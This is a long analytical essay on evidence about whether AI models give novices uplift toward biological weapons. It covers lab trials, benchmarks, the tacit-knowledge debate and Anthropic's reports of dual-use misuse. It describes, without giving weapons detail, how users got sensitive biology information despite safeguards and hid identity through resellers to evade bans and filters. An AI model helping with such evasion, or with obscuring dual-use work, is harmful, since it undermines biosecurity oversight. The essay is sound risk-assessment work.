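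It is harder to explain why forecasters gave different outbreak risks for similar success rates. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the model group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3 percent. In the hypothetical repeat, where a similar share succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.7 percent. The difference may be reasonable, because a jump in the success rate from 5 to 25 percent in a single year would suggest that models were improving fast and would be much more capable by 2028. It may also mean that forecasters' outbreak estimates were never closely tied to their views on what novices could do, but medians from separate questions can't show which explanation is right.

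The trial may not have caused the whole change. Forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by the second survey, and their estimates moved closer together. A comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial's results would have separated the two influences.

The small change seems reasonable, and someone who thought novices accounted for little of the risk had no reason to make a larger one. The forecasters' predictions for future trials look more doubtful. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 percent of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had first greatly overestimated the models and may then have overcorrected. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that 7 percent is too low for today's models, although only a new trial could show that.

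### A trial every six months

One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the benchmarks that companies use for each release. A company usually has a few days to a few weeks to decide whether to release a finished model. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out during those eight weeks.

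The trial cost $1.9 million. The METR post puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Adding another model to a trial may be straightforward in practice once researchers have recruited the participants, as the post suggests, but comparing several models separately requires enough people in each group. With a baseline of 6.6 percent, the standard formula gives about 440 people per group for 90 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2. A trial with just two groups would need nearly 900 people.

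A cheaper solution would be to preregister progress through intermediate steps as the main outcome. Researchers could also choose tasks that about half of the internet group can complete, because relative uplift is easier to detect at that rate than at a very low one. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend the opposite, a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, to leave room for a model to help. That works well if the model enables many people to succeed, but if it only doubles a tiny success rate, researchers will again be comparing counts as small as four and five.

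Another design compares models with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot, on AI research rather than biology, in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. A biology trial of this kind could show how much a new model improves on an older one, but it would also need an internet-only group to show how much either model adds beyond internet access.

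The proposal for regular trials assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. The METR post acknowledges that this assumption fails when a company can't reverse a release, as with an open-weight model.

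## Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

When the Active Site trial began in June 2025, AI models were already beating specialists on written tests of laboratory biology. The leading model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions in their own specialities. But in the trial, novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory with models of that generation completed no more of the core work than novices who had only the internet.

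*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices solving biology problems on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This makes it harder to believe that test scores and laboratory results disagree because novices can't use the information models can provide.

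### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio, using questions and tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions from six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, either with or without models. The time limit was an hour and a half for most questions and 13 hours for the longest task. People working with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers.

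The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. People with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

Expert scores were available for four of the benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts and 5.1 percent for novices without models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The results on six of the eight benchmarks also depend on the same ten people. Comparing each person's work with and without models helps, but ten people are too few to show how much the gain varies among novices.

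Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent, so many participants would have done better to copy a good model's answer. But novices with models beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and matched the models' average on a test about human pathogens.

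The participants also weren't good at telling which answers to trust. When they said they were 100 percent confident, people with models were right about 45 percent of the time, and people without models about 35 percent.

Models gave no advantage on one benchmark, a long design exercise on which people scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. All participants had received the most relevant published paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of the models' help on other benchmarks came from finding the right information. The exercise is weak evidence for this, because only about 15 people did it and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

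The study's claim about safeguards is weaker than it looks. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That figure is the share of participants whose written comments, as read by an AI model, did not mention difficulty. Participants could have met refusals without writing about them. The automated reading evidently made mistakes too, since it found refusals by a model in the comments of 22 percent of participants in the condition without models.

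### Five explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for puzzles like this one. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts tend to choose the first explanation that seems good enough and then look for evidence that supports it. They can nearly always find some, because most evidence is consistent with several explanations. For example, a fever is consistent with both flu and malaria, so it doesn't help a doctor tell them apart.

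Heuer told analysts to list every reasonable explanation first, then ask which evidence is inconsistent with each. They should prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. Evidence is useful when it is diagnostic, meaning more probable under one explanation than under its rivals.

Here there are at least five explanations for why models helped so much at a desk and not detectably in a laboratory:

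- Benchmarks measure something other than practical success.
- Novices in the laboratory drew out too little of what the models could do.
- The models did raise success in the laboratory, but the trial was too small to detect it.
- The models' help took the form of speed and partial progress, which a count of finished tasks misses.
- The models in the laboratory trial were soon outdated.

Outdated models can't account for the disagreement, because both studies used models from mid-2025.

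Poor use of the models can't fully explain the disagreement either, because the novices in the Scale AI study also got much less from the models than they could have, and still improved greatly. However, asking for help is easier on a benchmark, because specialists have already written the question in technical language and a user can paste it into a chatbot. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask and describe what they saw.

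The size of the laboratory trial probably explains only part of the disagreement. Novices without models had similar success rates in the two studies, about 5 percent in the Scale AI study and 6.6 percent in the laboratory, so it is reasonable to compare the ratios. The interval for the Scale AI study runs from roughly a 2.4-fold to a 5.3-fold gain, while the laboratory interval goes no higher than 2.62, so the two barely overlap. If models had multiplied success in the laboratory by three and a half, about 18 of the 77 people who had them would have finished the core tasks, instead of four. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, but it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the Scale AI study.

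The table compares the five explanations with the main evidence. "Partly against" means the evidence would be less likely if that explanation alone accounted for the disagreement.

| Evidence | Benchmarks measure something else | Novices drew out too little | Trial too small | Help came as speed | Models outdated | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies used mid-2025 models | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | Yes |
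| Novices at a desk used models badly but still gained | Fits | Partly against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Somewhat |
| The laboratory interval barely reaches the gain at a desk | Fits | Fits | Partly against | Fits | Fits | Somewhat |
| People with models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps | Partly against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Somewhat |
| On one task they requested materials sooner, but not the right ones | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly against | Fits | Somewhat |
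| Heavier use did not predict success | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| 40% never uploaded an image | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Both groups rated YouTube most helpful | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |

### How participants used the models

The last three rows are the findings that people are most likely to remember, and they do the least to settle the question.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful. This is weak evidence that the models were no use, because the researchers could check it on only one task, as too few people completed the others. The estimate was also very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have helped a good deal. Even a precise estimate showing no association would be hard to interpret, since people who are struggling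 may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

The image counts are weak evidence that novices used the models badly. Forty percent of the model group apparently never sent an image, even though a photograph can show a model something that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. But the researchers could not export files from Claude, so they counted only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models, and some of the 40 percent may have sent pictures to Claude. People who uploaded more images were also no more successful on the one task where the researchers could test this.

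Novices plausibly learn laboratory work better by watching than by reading, as YouTube's popularity suggests, but the survey compared YouTube with each model separately. YouTube could have come first even if most participants found AI more helpful than video but split their votes among Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The model group also spent more time with the models than with any single website.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. Participants may also have learned to recognise bad advice, or have started with unrealistic hopes.

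Participants' requests for materials are more informative. On one task, participants had to choose the correct materials from a long inventory. Those with models submitted their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates because the models often recommended the wrong ones. A confident wrong answer can make someone faster without bringing them closer to finishing. This is evidence that speed isn't the whole explanation, at least for that task.

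People with models led at 21 of 22 steps, which is the best evidence that the models gave some practical help. For each of four tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate an 81 to 96 percent probability that people with models were more likely to reach a later step. Such a consistent lead suggests that benchmarks have some connection to laboratory work. But the steps depend on one another, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the results support a small benefit more than a large one.

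Each explanation has something against it, and several could be partly right. A moderate version of the first has the least against it. Answering questions is probably related to practical success, but a large gain in answering questions produces only a small gain in practical success. An analyst following Directive 203 might say that this is likely (55 to 80 percent) the main reason for the disagreement. The analyst would have low confidence in that judgement because it comes from comparing two studies with different people, tasks and measures.

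### Studies that would separate the explanations

A single study could test the link directly by giving the same people both kinds of task. Researchers would randomly assign novices to work with or without models, then give them a written test followed by harmless laboratory work that about half of the group without models can finish. If the models produced a large gain on the test and a small, precisely measured gain in the laboratory, the first explanation would be right. Similar gains on both would suggest that the Active Site trial was too small.

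Adding a third group would show how much of the gap between test scores and laboratory results comes from how people use the models. This group would have the same models, plus help phrasing their questions from someone who is skilled with chatbots but knows no biology. If they did much better than people using the models alone, poor use would explain a good part of the gap. All participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of general training in using models before random assignment, so another short course might not test this well enough.

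Researchers could run the trial longer to find out whether models only make people faster. If people without models eventually catch up, the benefit was only speed, but if they level off at a lower success rate, the models enabled some people to do what they otherwise couldn't. Speed may still matter to someone who has limited money or fears discovery.

Researchers should publish what each explanation predicts before they start. All five are flexible enough to fit most results afterwards.

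### Newer tests

Outscoring experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61 percent on the virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. A model SecureBio tested in April 2026 had already exceeded every expert score on its knowledge tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology test and did worse than earlier models on two other benchmarks.

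Comparing models with experts on such benchmarks is no longer useful, because the result is now the same for every leading model. People often call these benchmarks saturated, but strictly that means models score so close to the maximum that they have no room to improve, and a model at 61 percent still has plenty. The high score does not seem to come from shortcuts in the questions, since the model did equally well on a version that SecureBio had revised to resist them. SecureBio left refused questions out of the calculation, so the score reflects what the model knows, which is more than an ordinary customer would get from it.

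Several tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, are closer to research than to an examination. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them:

| Test | What the model or the testers do | A limit on what the result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | The model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis | It uses only 21 experimental results |
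| EUREKA-Bench | The model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology | The work is entirely digital |
| Simulated laboratory automation, by Sequitur Research | The model plans and runs several weeks of harmless laboratory work | The laboratory is simulated, and well equipped |
| Ideas for new threats | Two experts in pandemic science question a model without safeguards | Two people, using deliberately simple prompts |

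Bio-Probe's 21 results come from seven academics who had not shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But if OpenAI simply counted correct predictions, and half the hypotheses were true, a model would have to get at least 15 of the 21 right to make guessing an unlikely explanation. The results are also not fully independent, since some come from the same academic.

In the simulated laboratory, the model had to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. These tasks cover more of a real project than a written question does. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. OpenAI also has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

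Turner quotes the two pandemic experts' judgment that GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at inventing new threats because it had trouble combining known ideas in original ways. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. This is a sensible way to test what a beginner would get from the model, but if beginners usually get less than the model can provide, the test will understate what a more skilled user could get.

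These tests measure the model's abilities in more detail, which is valuable as models start to do more of the work themselves. But none of them compares people who have the model with people who don't, so they can't show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results has closed.

### Does the method work?

Intelligence agencies have taught analysis of competing hypotheses for years, but researchers have tested it only a few times, with disappointing results. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave analysts a problem for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. One group had recently trained in the method and used it, while the other, from the same cohort, had no such training. The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another.

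*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how those analysts had reached their answers. Trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed. This paper and the 2018 one report on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reported a new experiment with evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Again, people using the method did no better than people without it.

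The way the method scores explanations may be part of the problem. An analyst who counts the evidence against each explanation ignores how probable each one was to begin with. A far-fetched explanation can remain in consideration because nobody has looked for evidence against it. The method also gives little weight to supporting evidence, even when that evidence strongly favours one explanation and should make it more probable.

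Defenders can reply that these experiments supplied the possible answers, but in real cases, thinking of them is often the hardest part. In 2002, for example, hardly any analysts considered that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons and declined to prove it. This defence is reasonable, but testing it would require experiments in which people come up with the explanations themselves.

The table is still useful for showing one's reasoning. A reader who thinks the YouTube finding is diagnostic can point to that row and say which explanation it counts against. Filling in the table also exposes the common mistake of quoting a memorable finding in support of one explanation without checking whether it fits the others. But the table can't supply a probability, and the "likely" above is a judgement that another analyst might not share. A company that wants a probability would do better to ask several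 people separately and combine their answers. In the 2018 experiment, Mandel and colleagues found that accuracy improved substantially when they corrected analysts' probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them.

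## The assumption that hands-on skill is the barrier

Novices may do worse in a laboratory than test scores suggest because laboratory work takes skill that nobody can learn from an explanation. Some people assume that this skill keeps biological weapons out of reach, however much a model can explain. That would be a reason to worry much less about better chatbots, but if the assumption is wrong, companies and governments may be relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

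Directive 203 requires analysts to state assumptions like this one. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes a technique for finding and testing them, called the key assumptions check. Analysts write down their judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. For each item, they ask why they believe it, whether it was once true but is less so now, when it would fail, and what would show that it had failed.

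*Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, applies it to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. People assumed that the killer was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue car. Anyone who had treated the assumptions as facts would have ignored the blue car.

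*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) points out that these techniques have had little systematic evaluation. The check is a list of good questions, but there is little evidence that using it makes analysts more accurate.

### What counts as tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to two writers. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek described buyers and sellers acting on local knowledge that they often couldn't put into words. In 1966 Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely on know-how absorbed through practice and tradition.

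People now use "tacit knowledge" to mean several different things. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes muscle memory, undocumented adjustments that someone could describe if asked, and "communal" knowledge that comes from combining many specialities. It suggests that AI assistants might do little for muscle memory but could help with the other two. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, uses "communal" to mean what a team learns by working together and no single member fully knows. A model may be good at combining published work from many fields, but it can't supply what a particular team has learned about its own equipment. Two people could therefore disagree about whether AI supplies communal knowledge because they define it differently.

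AI companies have tested for tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, describes questions "meant to be obscure to anyone not working in the field". Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63 percent, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. Because the questions have written answers, they can test only knowledge that someone has managed to write down.

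If we define tacit knowledge as whatever nobody can put into words, then by definition a model can't explain it. But this doesn't establish how much of the skill in a real project is tacit, or whether people can acquire it without a teacher.

### The case from past programmes

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University has studied how American analysts assess biological weapons. According to Patel's write-up of her 2013 talk, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on knowledge that people can write down and forget the tacit knowledge the work requires. Her cases, listed in Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, include the supposed mobile plants in Iraq. Analysts could check that such plants were technically plausible, but the plants would also have needed people who could run them.

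Writing more recently for Centrum Balticum, Vogel called the possibility of AI contributing to biological weapons "distant". She also wrote that AI systems can't evaluate the tacit side of weapons work, but she was discussing AI as a tool for analysts, so this isn't evidence that a model can't help someone learn a skill.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has looked more closely at the programmes themselves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that gathering the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and covers five programmes. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, where she disputes the idea that each new technology removes the need for expertise. Her case has four main premises:

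1. Written instructions leave out skills that the work requires.
2. People acquire those skills by working side by side for a long time, and some of the knowledge belongs to teams and organisations instead of individuals.
3. Secret groups learn badly, because avoiding detection pushes them towards forms of management that hinder learning.
4. A model supplies more instructions, which a novice can't check or adapt to local conditions.

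There is good evidence that written instructions are incomplete. When a Soviet institute sent a biological weapon it had designed to another site for production, the staff there had extensive protocols and samples but still couldn't make it. Production took five years, and scientists from the institute had to work alongside them. The staff were professionals, so novices with the same documents would presumably have done worse. Outside biology, the United States had trouble after the Cold War reproducing a foam used in its Trident missile warheads, partly because people who knew how to make it had retired.

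It is less clear what state programmes show about small groups. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the reviewers mostly admire Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, but one of them, Alexander Montgomery, wondered how the Soviet programme had produced anything given its many troubles. Those troubles make it a poor test of what newer genetic methods could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself blames political interference, secrecy, shortages and bad management as well as lost skills, so a programme's failure doesn't show how much any one of these mattered.

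Jacques Hymans objected that the book doesn't say clearly what counts as success. Armies wanted weapons that were predictable and safe for their own troops, but a terrorist might not care about either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she defines success as a working weapon, including its means of delivery, that can cause mass casualties. A group could therefore kill people and still count as having failed under her definition.

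Other differences make small groups less likely to succeed than states. Small groups usually have less money and fewer specialists, and they may be hiding from the authorities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges that Aum Shinrikyo, the only terrorist group in her book, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. The historical record therefore contains very little direct evidence about the lone actors and small cells that worry people most.

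The programmes also ended long before language models existed. Lynn Eden, introducing the roundtable, asked whether the book's claims would hold for a new method of gene editing, and "how would we know?" Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote in her reply that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". She was arguing against letting hostile groups waste their time on such weapons, but the remark also applies to her own premises. The Soviet staff had documents or visiting colleagues to help them, but they could not photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what had gone wrong.

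She answers that a novice wouldn't recognise bad advice, and that even perfect advice doesn't confer skill. George Mason University (2024), summarising an interview with her, adds that new tools require new expertise. But failing to spot mistakes matters less when there are fewer of them, and 2026 models no longer make some of the mistakes that misled participants in the Active Site trial. Her point about bad advice may therefore get weaker every year, even if her point about skill does not.

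Her point about whole projects is stronger, and people who test models often neglect it. Each stage of a weapons programme needs different skills, and the stages have to fit together. Suppose a project has six stages and a group has a 50 percent chance of getting through each. Its overall chance of success is about 1.6 percent. If a model raises the chance to 60 percent at two stages, the overall chance rises only to about 2.3 percent. If it does so at all six, the overall chance is about 4.7 percent, nearly triple the original. This example uses invented figures and treats the stages as independent, but it shows why a result from one stage is weak evidence about the whole project.

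### The case against the barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that reliance on tacit knowledge gives safety assessments a false sense of security. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety assessments assume that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.
2. People without formal training have carried out difficult technical projects using written sources.
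3. The skill in such projects breaks down into capabilities that someone can describe in words.
4. AI models can already describe them accurately.

Brent and McKelvey conclude that existing assessments underestimate the risk.

The criticism of the assessments is fair in the case of OpenAI, which assumed that tacit knowledge is a bottleneck when it chose questions to cover the areas where it thought this would be so. The criticism applies less to Anthropic, which treats the importance of tacit knowledge as disputed and still judged that Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons.

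The main example of an untrained person succeeding is the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself from the internet. His success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can do such work without a teacher. It doesn't show how often people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose him for having succeeded, and people who gave up, injured themselves or were caught early rarely leave a detailed account.

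He also worked in a different field. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey assert that what he did was more complex than the relevant laboratory biology. That may be so, but a long procedure that tolerates mistakes can depend less on tacit skill than a short one that fails for reasons a beginner can't see. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, which is a reason for caution in applying his example to biology.

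The Norwegian case also supports a different conclusion from the one Brent and McKelvey draw. The attacker's notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that his instructions didn't cover, so he did need practical skill, and he got it by practising alone, without AI. If the case shows that the barrier is low, then it was already low with the internet of 2011, so the case doesn't establish how much an AI model adds.

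The claim that skill breaks down into describable parts is plausible, but describing a skill doesn't convey it. A swimming teacher can explain every movement, but the pupil still has to practice in the water, though many people learn to swim without a teacher.

Brent and McKelvey tested three AI models from 2024 by talking with them, and judged their guidance accurate. They didn't have novices try to follow the guidance, and they had no comparison group. Brent is a biologist, so he knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which a beginner might not be able to do.

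### What novices learned without a teacher

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book adopts the sociologist Harry Collins's view that tacit knowledge passes between people only through direct contact, even when they could put it into words. Video challenges this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does, which would help to explain YouTube's popularity in the Active Site trial. But YouTube is part of the baseline, so whatever people learn from it lowers the barrier without counting as uplift from AI.

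Unlike a video, a teacher can also see what a learner is doing wrong, and a model that receives pictures might be able to do some of this. Romero-Severson and colleagues think AI could help to transfer tacit knowledge, though their ten-person pilot was too small to establish it. Uploading more images didn't predict success in the Active Site trial, but the interval for the odds ratio (0.59 to 1.52) is compatible with a moderate benefit. The trial's participants sent still images to 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with live video.

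The researchers expected one task in the trial to be hard because it involves tacit knowledge that beginners traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the people without a model completed it. In the internet group, scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success on that task. Prior biology experience did not, but everyone was a novice, so their experience can't have varied much.

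Novices did far worse than expected on other tasks, but their low success rates are partly evidence of bad explanations, not of a lack of manual skill. Choosing the right materials, for example, depends on knowledge that people can write down, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Better explanations might have raised the success rates.

Specialists evidently can't always predict which skills a beginner will struggle with. Anyone who claims that a particular skill will stop an attacker should therefore be able to cite a test of it. The trial doesn't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about whole projects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate.

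After the check, it is still reasonable to assume that lack of practical skill makes most beginners slow and likely to fail. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that this will remain true no matter what a model can explain, because it comes from programmes without AI and from a trial of models that are now out of date.

### Explaining is not the same as enabling

The opposite assumption is that a person can do whatever a model can explain. Anyone who cites a benchmark score as proof that novices can build weapons relies on this assumption, though few people would defend it in those words. Brent and McKelvey come close to assuming this when they conclude that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

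| Question | Hands-on skill keeps weapons out of reach | Whatever a model can explain, a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Why believe it? | Professionals with full written instructions have failed | Some untrained people have taught themselves difficult work |
| When would it fail? | When beginners can get good feedback on their own practice without a mentor | When users can't recognise a wrong answer or describe what went wrong |
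| What would show that it had failed? | Novices with a model do about as well as novices with a teacher | Novices with a model that gives correct advice still do much worse than novices with a teacher |

The Active Site trial is strong evidence against the opposite assumption, that hands-on skill is not the barrier, at least for 2025. That assumption could become more accurate if machines take over more of the manual work. Vogel mentions remotely operated automated laboratories as a possible future concern, though using them would require its own expertise.

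Overconfidence that hands-on skill is a barrier could lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards. Exaggerating how easy the weapons are to make may encourage people to try. According to a review in the 2016 roundtable, al-Qaeda's deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri said of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to make.

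One trial could test both assumptions. Researchers would randomly assign novices to learn a harmless laboratory task from correct written instructions, from a current model that can see their work, or from an experienced teacher. If the teacher's pupils did far better than everyone else, personal instruction would still matter a lot for that task. If the model's users nearly matched them and the people with written instructions didn't, the model would be replacing part of what a teacher does. If all three groups did equally well, the task would never have depended on a teacher. The researchers would need to repeat the trial with several tasks, because the task that last surprised specialists was one they thought they understood.

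## Reading intent from records of use

Companies' records of how customers use their models might show how many people want to build a weapon, which uplift trials can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

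Interpreting these cases requires distinguishing between capability (what someone is able to do), activity (what they are doing) and intent (what they want to achieve). Records of use show activity directly, because the company holds the messages. They can also show something about capability, such as whether a laboratory seems to have the samples it discusses, but they show intent only if the user reveals it.

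Intent is hard to infer from activity in biology because much research is dual-use, meaning that its results can help or harm. Someone developing a vaccine needs to know what makes a virus dangerous, and so does someone who wants to make the virus worse. If both would ask Claude the same question, an analyst can't tell from the question which of them asked it, however alarming it sounds. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), prefers the term "multi-use" because the same work can be civilian, defensive or offensive.

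Intent is often easier to read in cases involving conventional weapons. In another part of its report, Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. That sequence makes the software's purpose clear, and none of the biology cases includes evidence like it.

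### The five cases

| Type of case | What Anthropic saw | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research at a military institute | A grant application for work that would make a virus more harmful, which Claude's filters blocked; later, research documents that Claude helped to edit | The research had gone beyond a proposal |
| Virus research planned over several weeks | Thousands of messages from one researcher, all to Anthropic's weakest class of models | The plan was at an early stage, the group probably had samples, and Claude's help was limited |
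| Virus research at a state-linked laboratory | A full grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or make one more harmful |
| Toxin research with a stated medical aim | A database and design software, built within a state-supported programme | The same tools could produce harmful compounds |
| Toxin research for a national programme | Progress reports that the researcher asked Claude to keep vague | The researcher was deliberately obscuring what the work involved |

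Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases. In both toxin cases, it said this was because the users were in regions it doesn't serve. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It wrote, "we do not assert that they intended harm", and said the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also warned that its report covers the most notable cases it found, not typical misuse.

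Some of the company's other conclusions are bolder. In the military case, it first concluded that highly concerning research "is ongoing at these facilities". Its evidence at that point was the clientele of a platform that gave researchers access to AI models, and a funding application, but people usually apply for funding before they do the work. The research documents found later are better evidence, but they described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, not gains. This could be a disguise, or it could mean that the project had changed.

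Anthropic says all its evidence in the second case points to a plan in its "very early phases", but it also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. Both could be true if an established laboratory was planning a new project, though the company doesn't say so.

It also describes Claude's contribution to this project as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Most scientists wouldn't call coming up with and designing studies clerical. Anthropic considers the help limited partly because these models can't perform expert-level research tasks. That is reasonable, but Anthropic is inferring uplift from the models' general ability, without a baseline.

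Anthropic states no confidence levels in these five cases, though it does elsewhere in the same report. For example, it assesses with "medium confidence" that a contractor ran a surveillance operation for government clients. Readers need confidence levels more in the biology cases, where the evidence allows several interpretations.

### Why would an innocent scientist hide?

Common Dreams quotes an NBC News report that in each case Anthropic suspected that the user was linked to a government or military in a barred country, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. How worrying the concealment is depends on how often scientists with ordinary aims also hide their location and identity.

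Ordinary researchers seem to get round regional bans on ChatGPT often. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise wording typical of ChatGPT, then applied it to the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, about 22 percent of preprints from China, where OpenAI didn't allow access, showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11 percent from countries with legal access. Use was also higher in barred countries among biology and medicine preprints alone. The method detects help with writing, which scientists who don't publish in their first language may particularly want, so it doesn't show how many used ChatGPT to plan experiments.

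Many people who use AI models through anonymous accounts may be buying access from someone else. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 92 projects from two AI conferences that used commercial language models, 21 of which had gone through at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 such resellers in 187 papers, most of them by authors in places such as China. The researchers don't treat buying from a reseller as misconduct in itself. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, so an account's anonymity may reflect how the seller does business rather than anything about the customer.

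This matters for at least two of the cases. The grant application for the state-linked laboratory came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the false identity on the account was probably the reseller's. In the military case, the platform's developer described academic researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked. Some customers may not know which model they are using. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) describes a separate surveillance case in which a user with suspected links to the Chinese military thought he was using a Chinese model, but his requests were going to Claude.

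People also want to avoid refusals for ordinary reasons. Sørensen (2026) writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's limits on biology have frustrated many people doing legitimate work.

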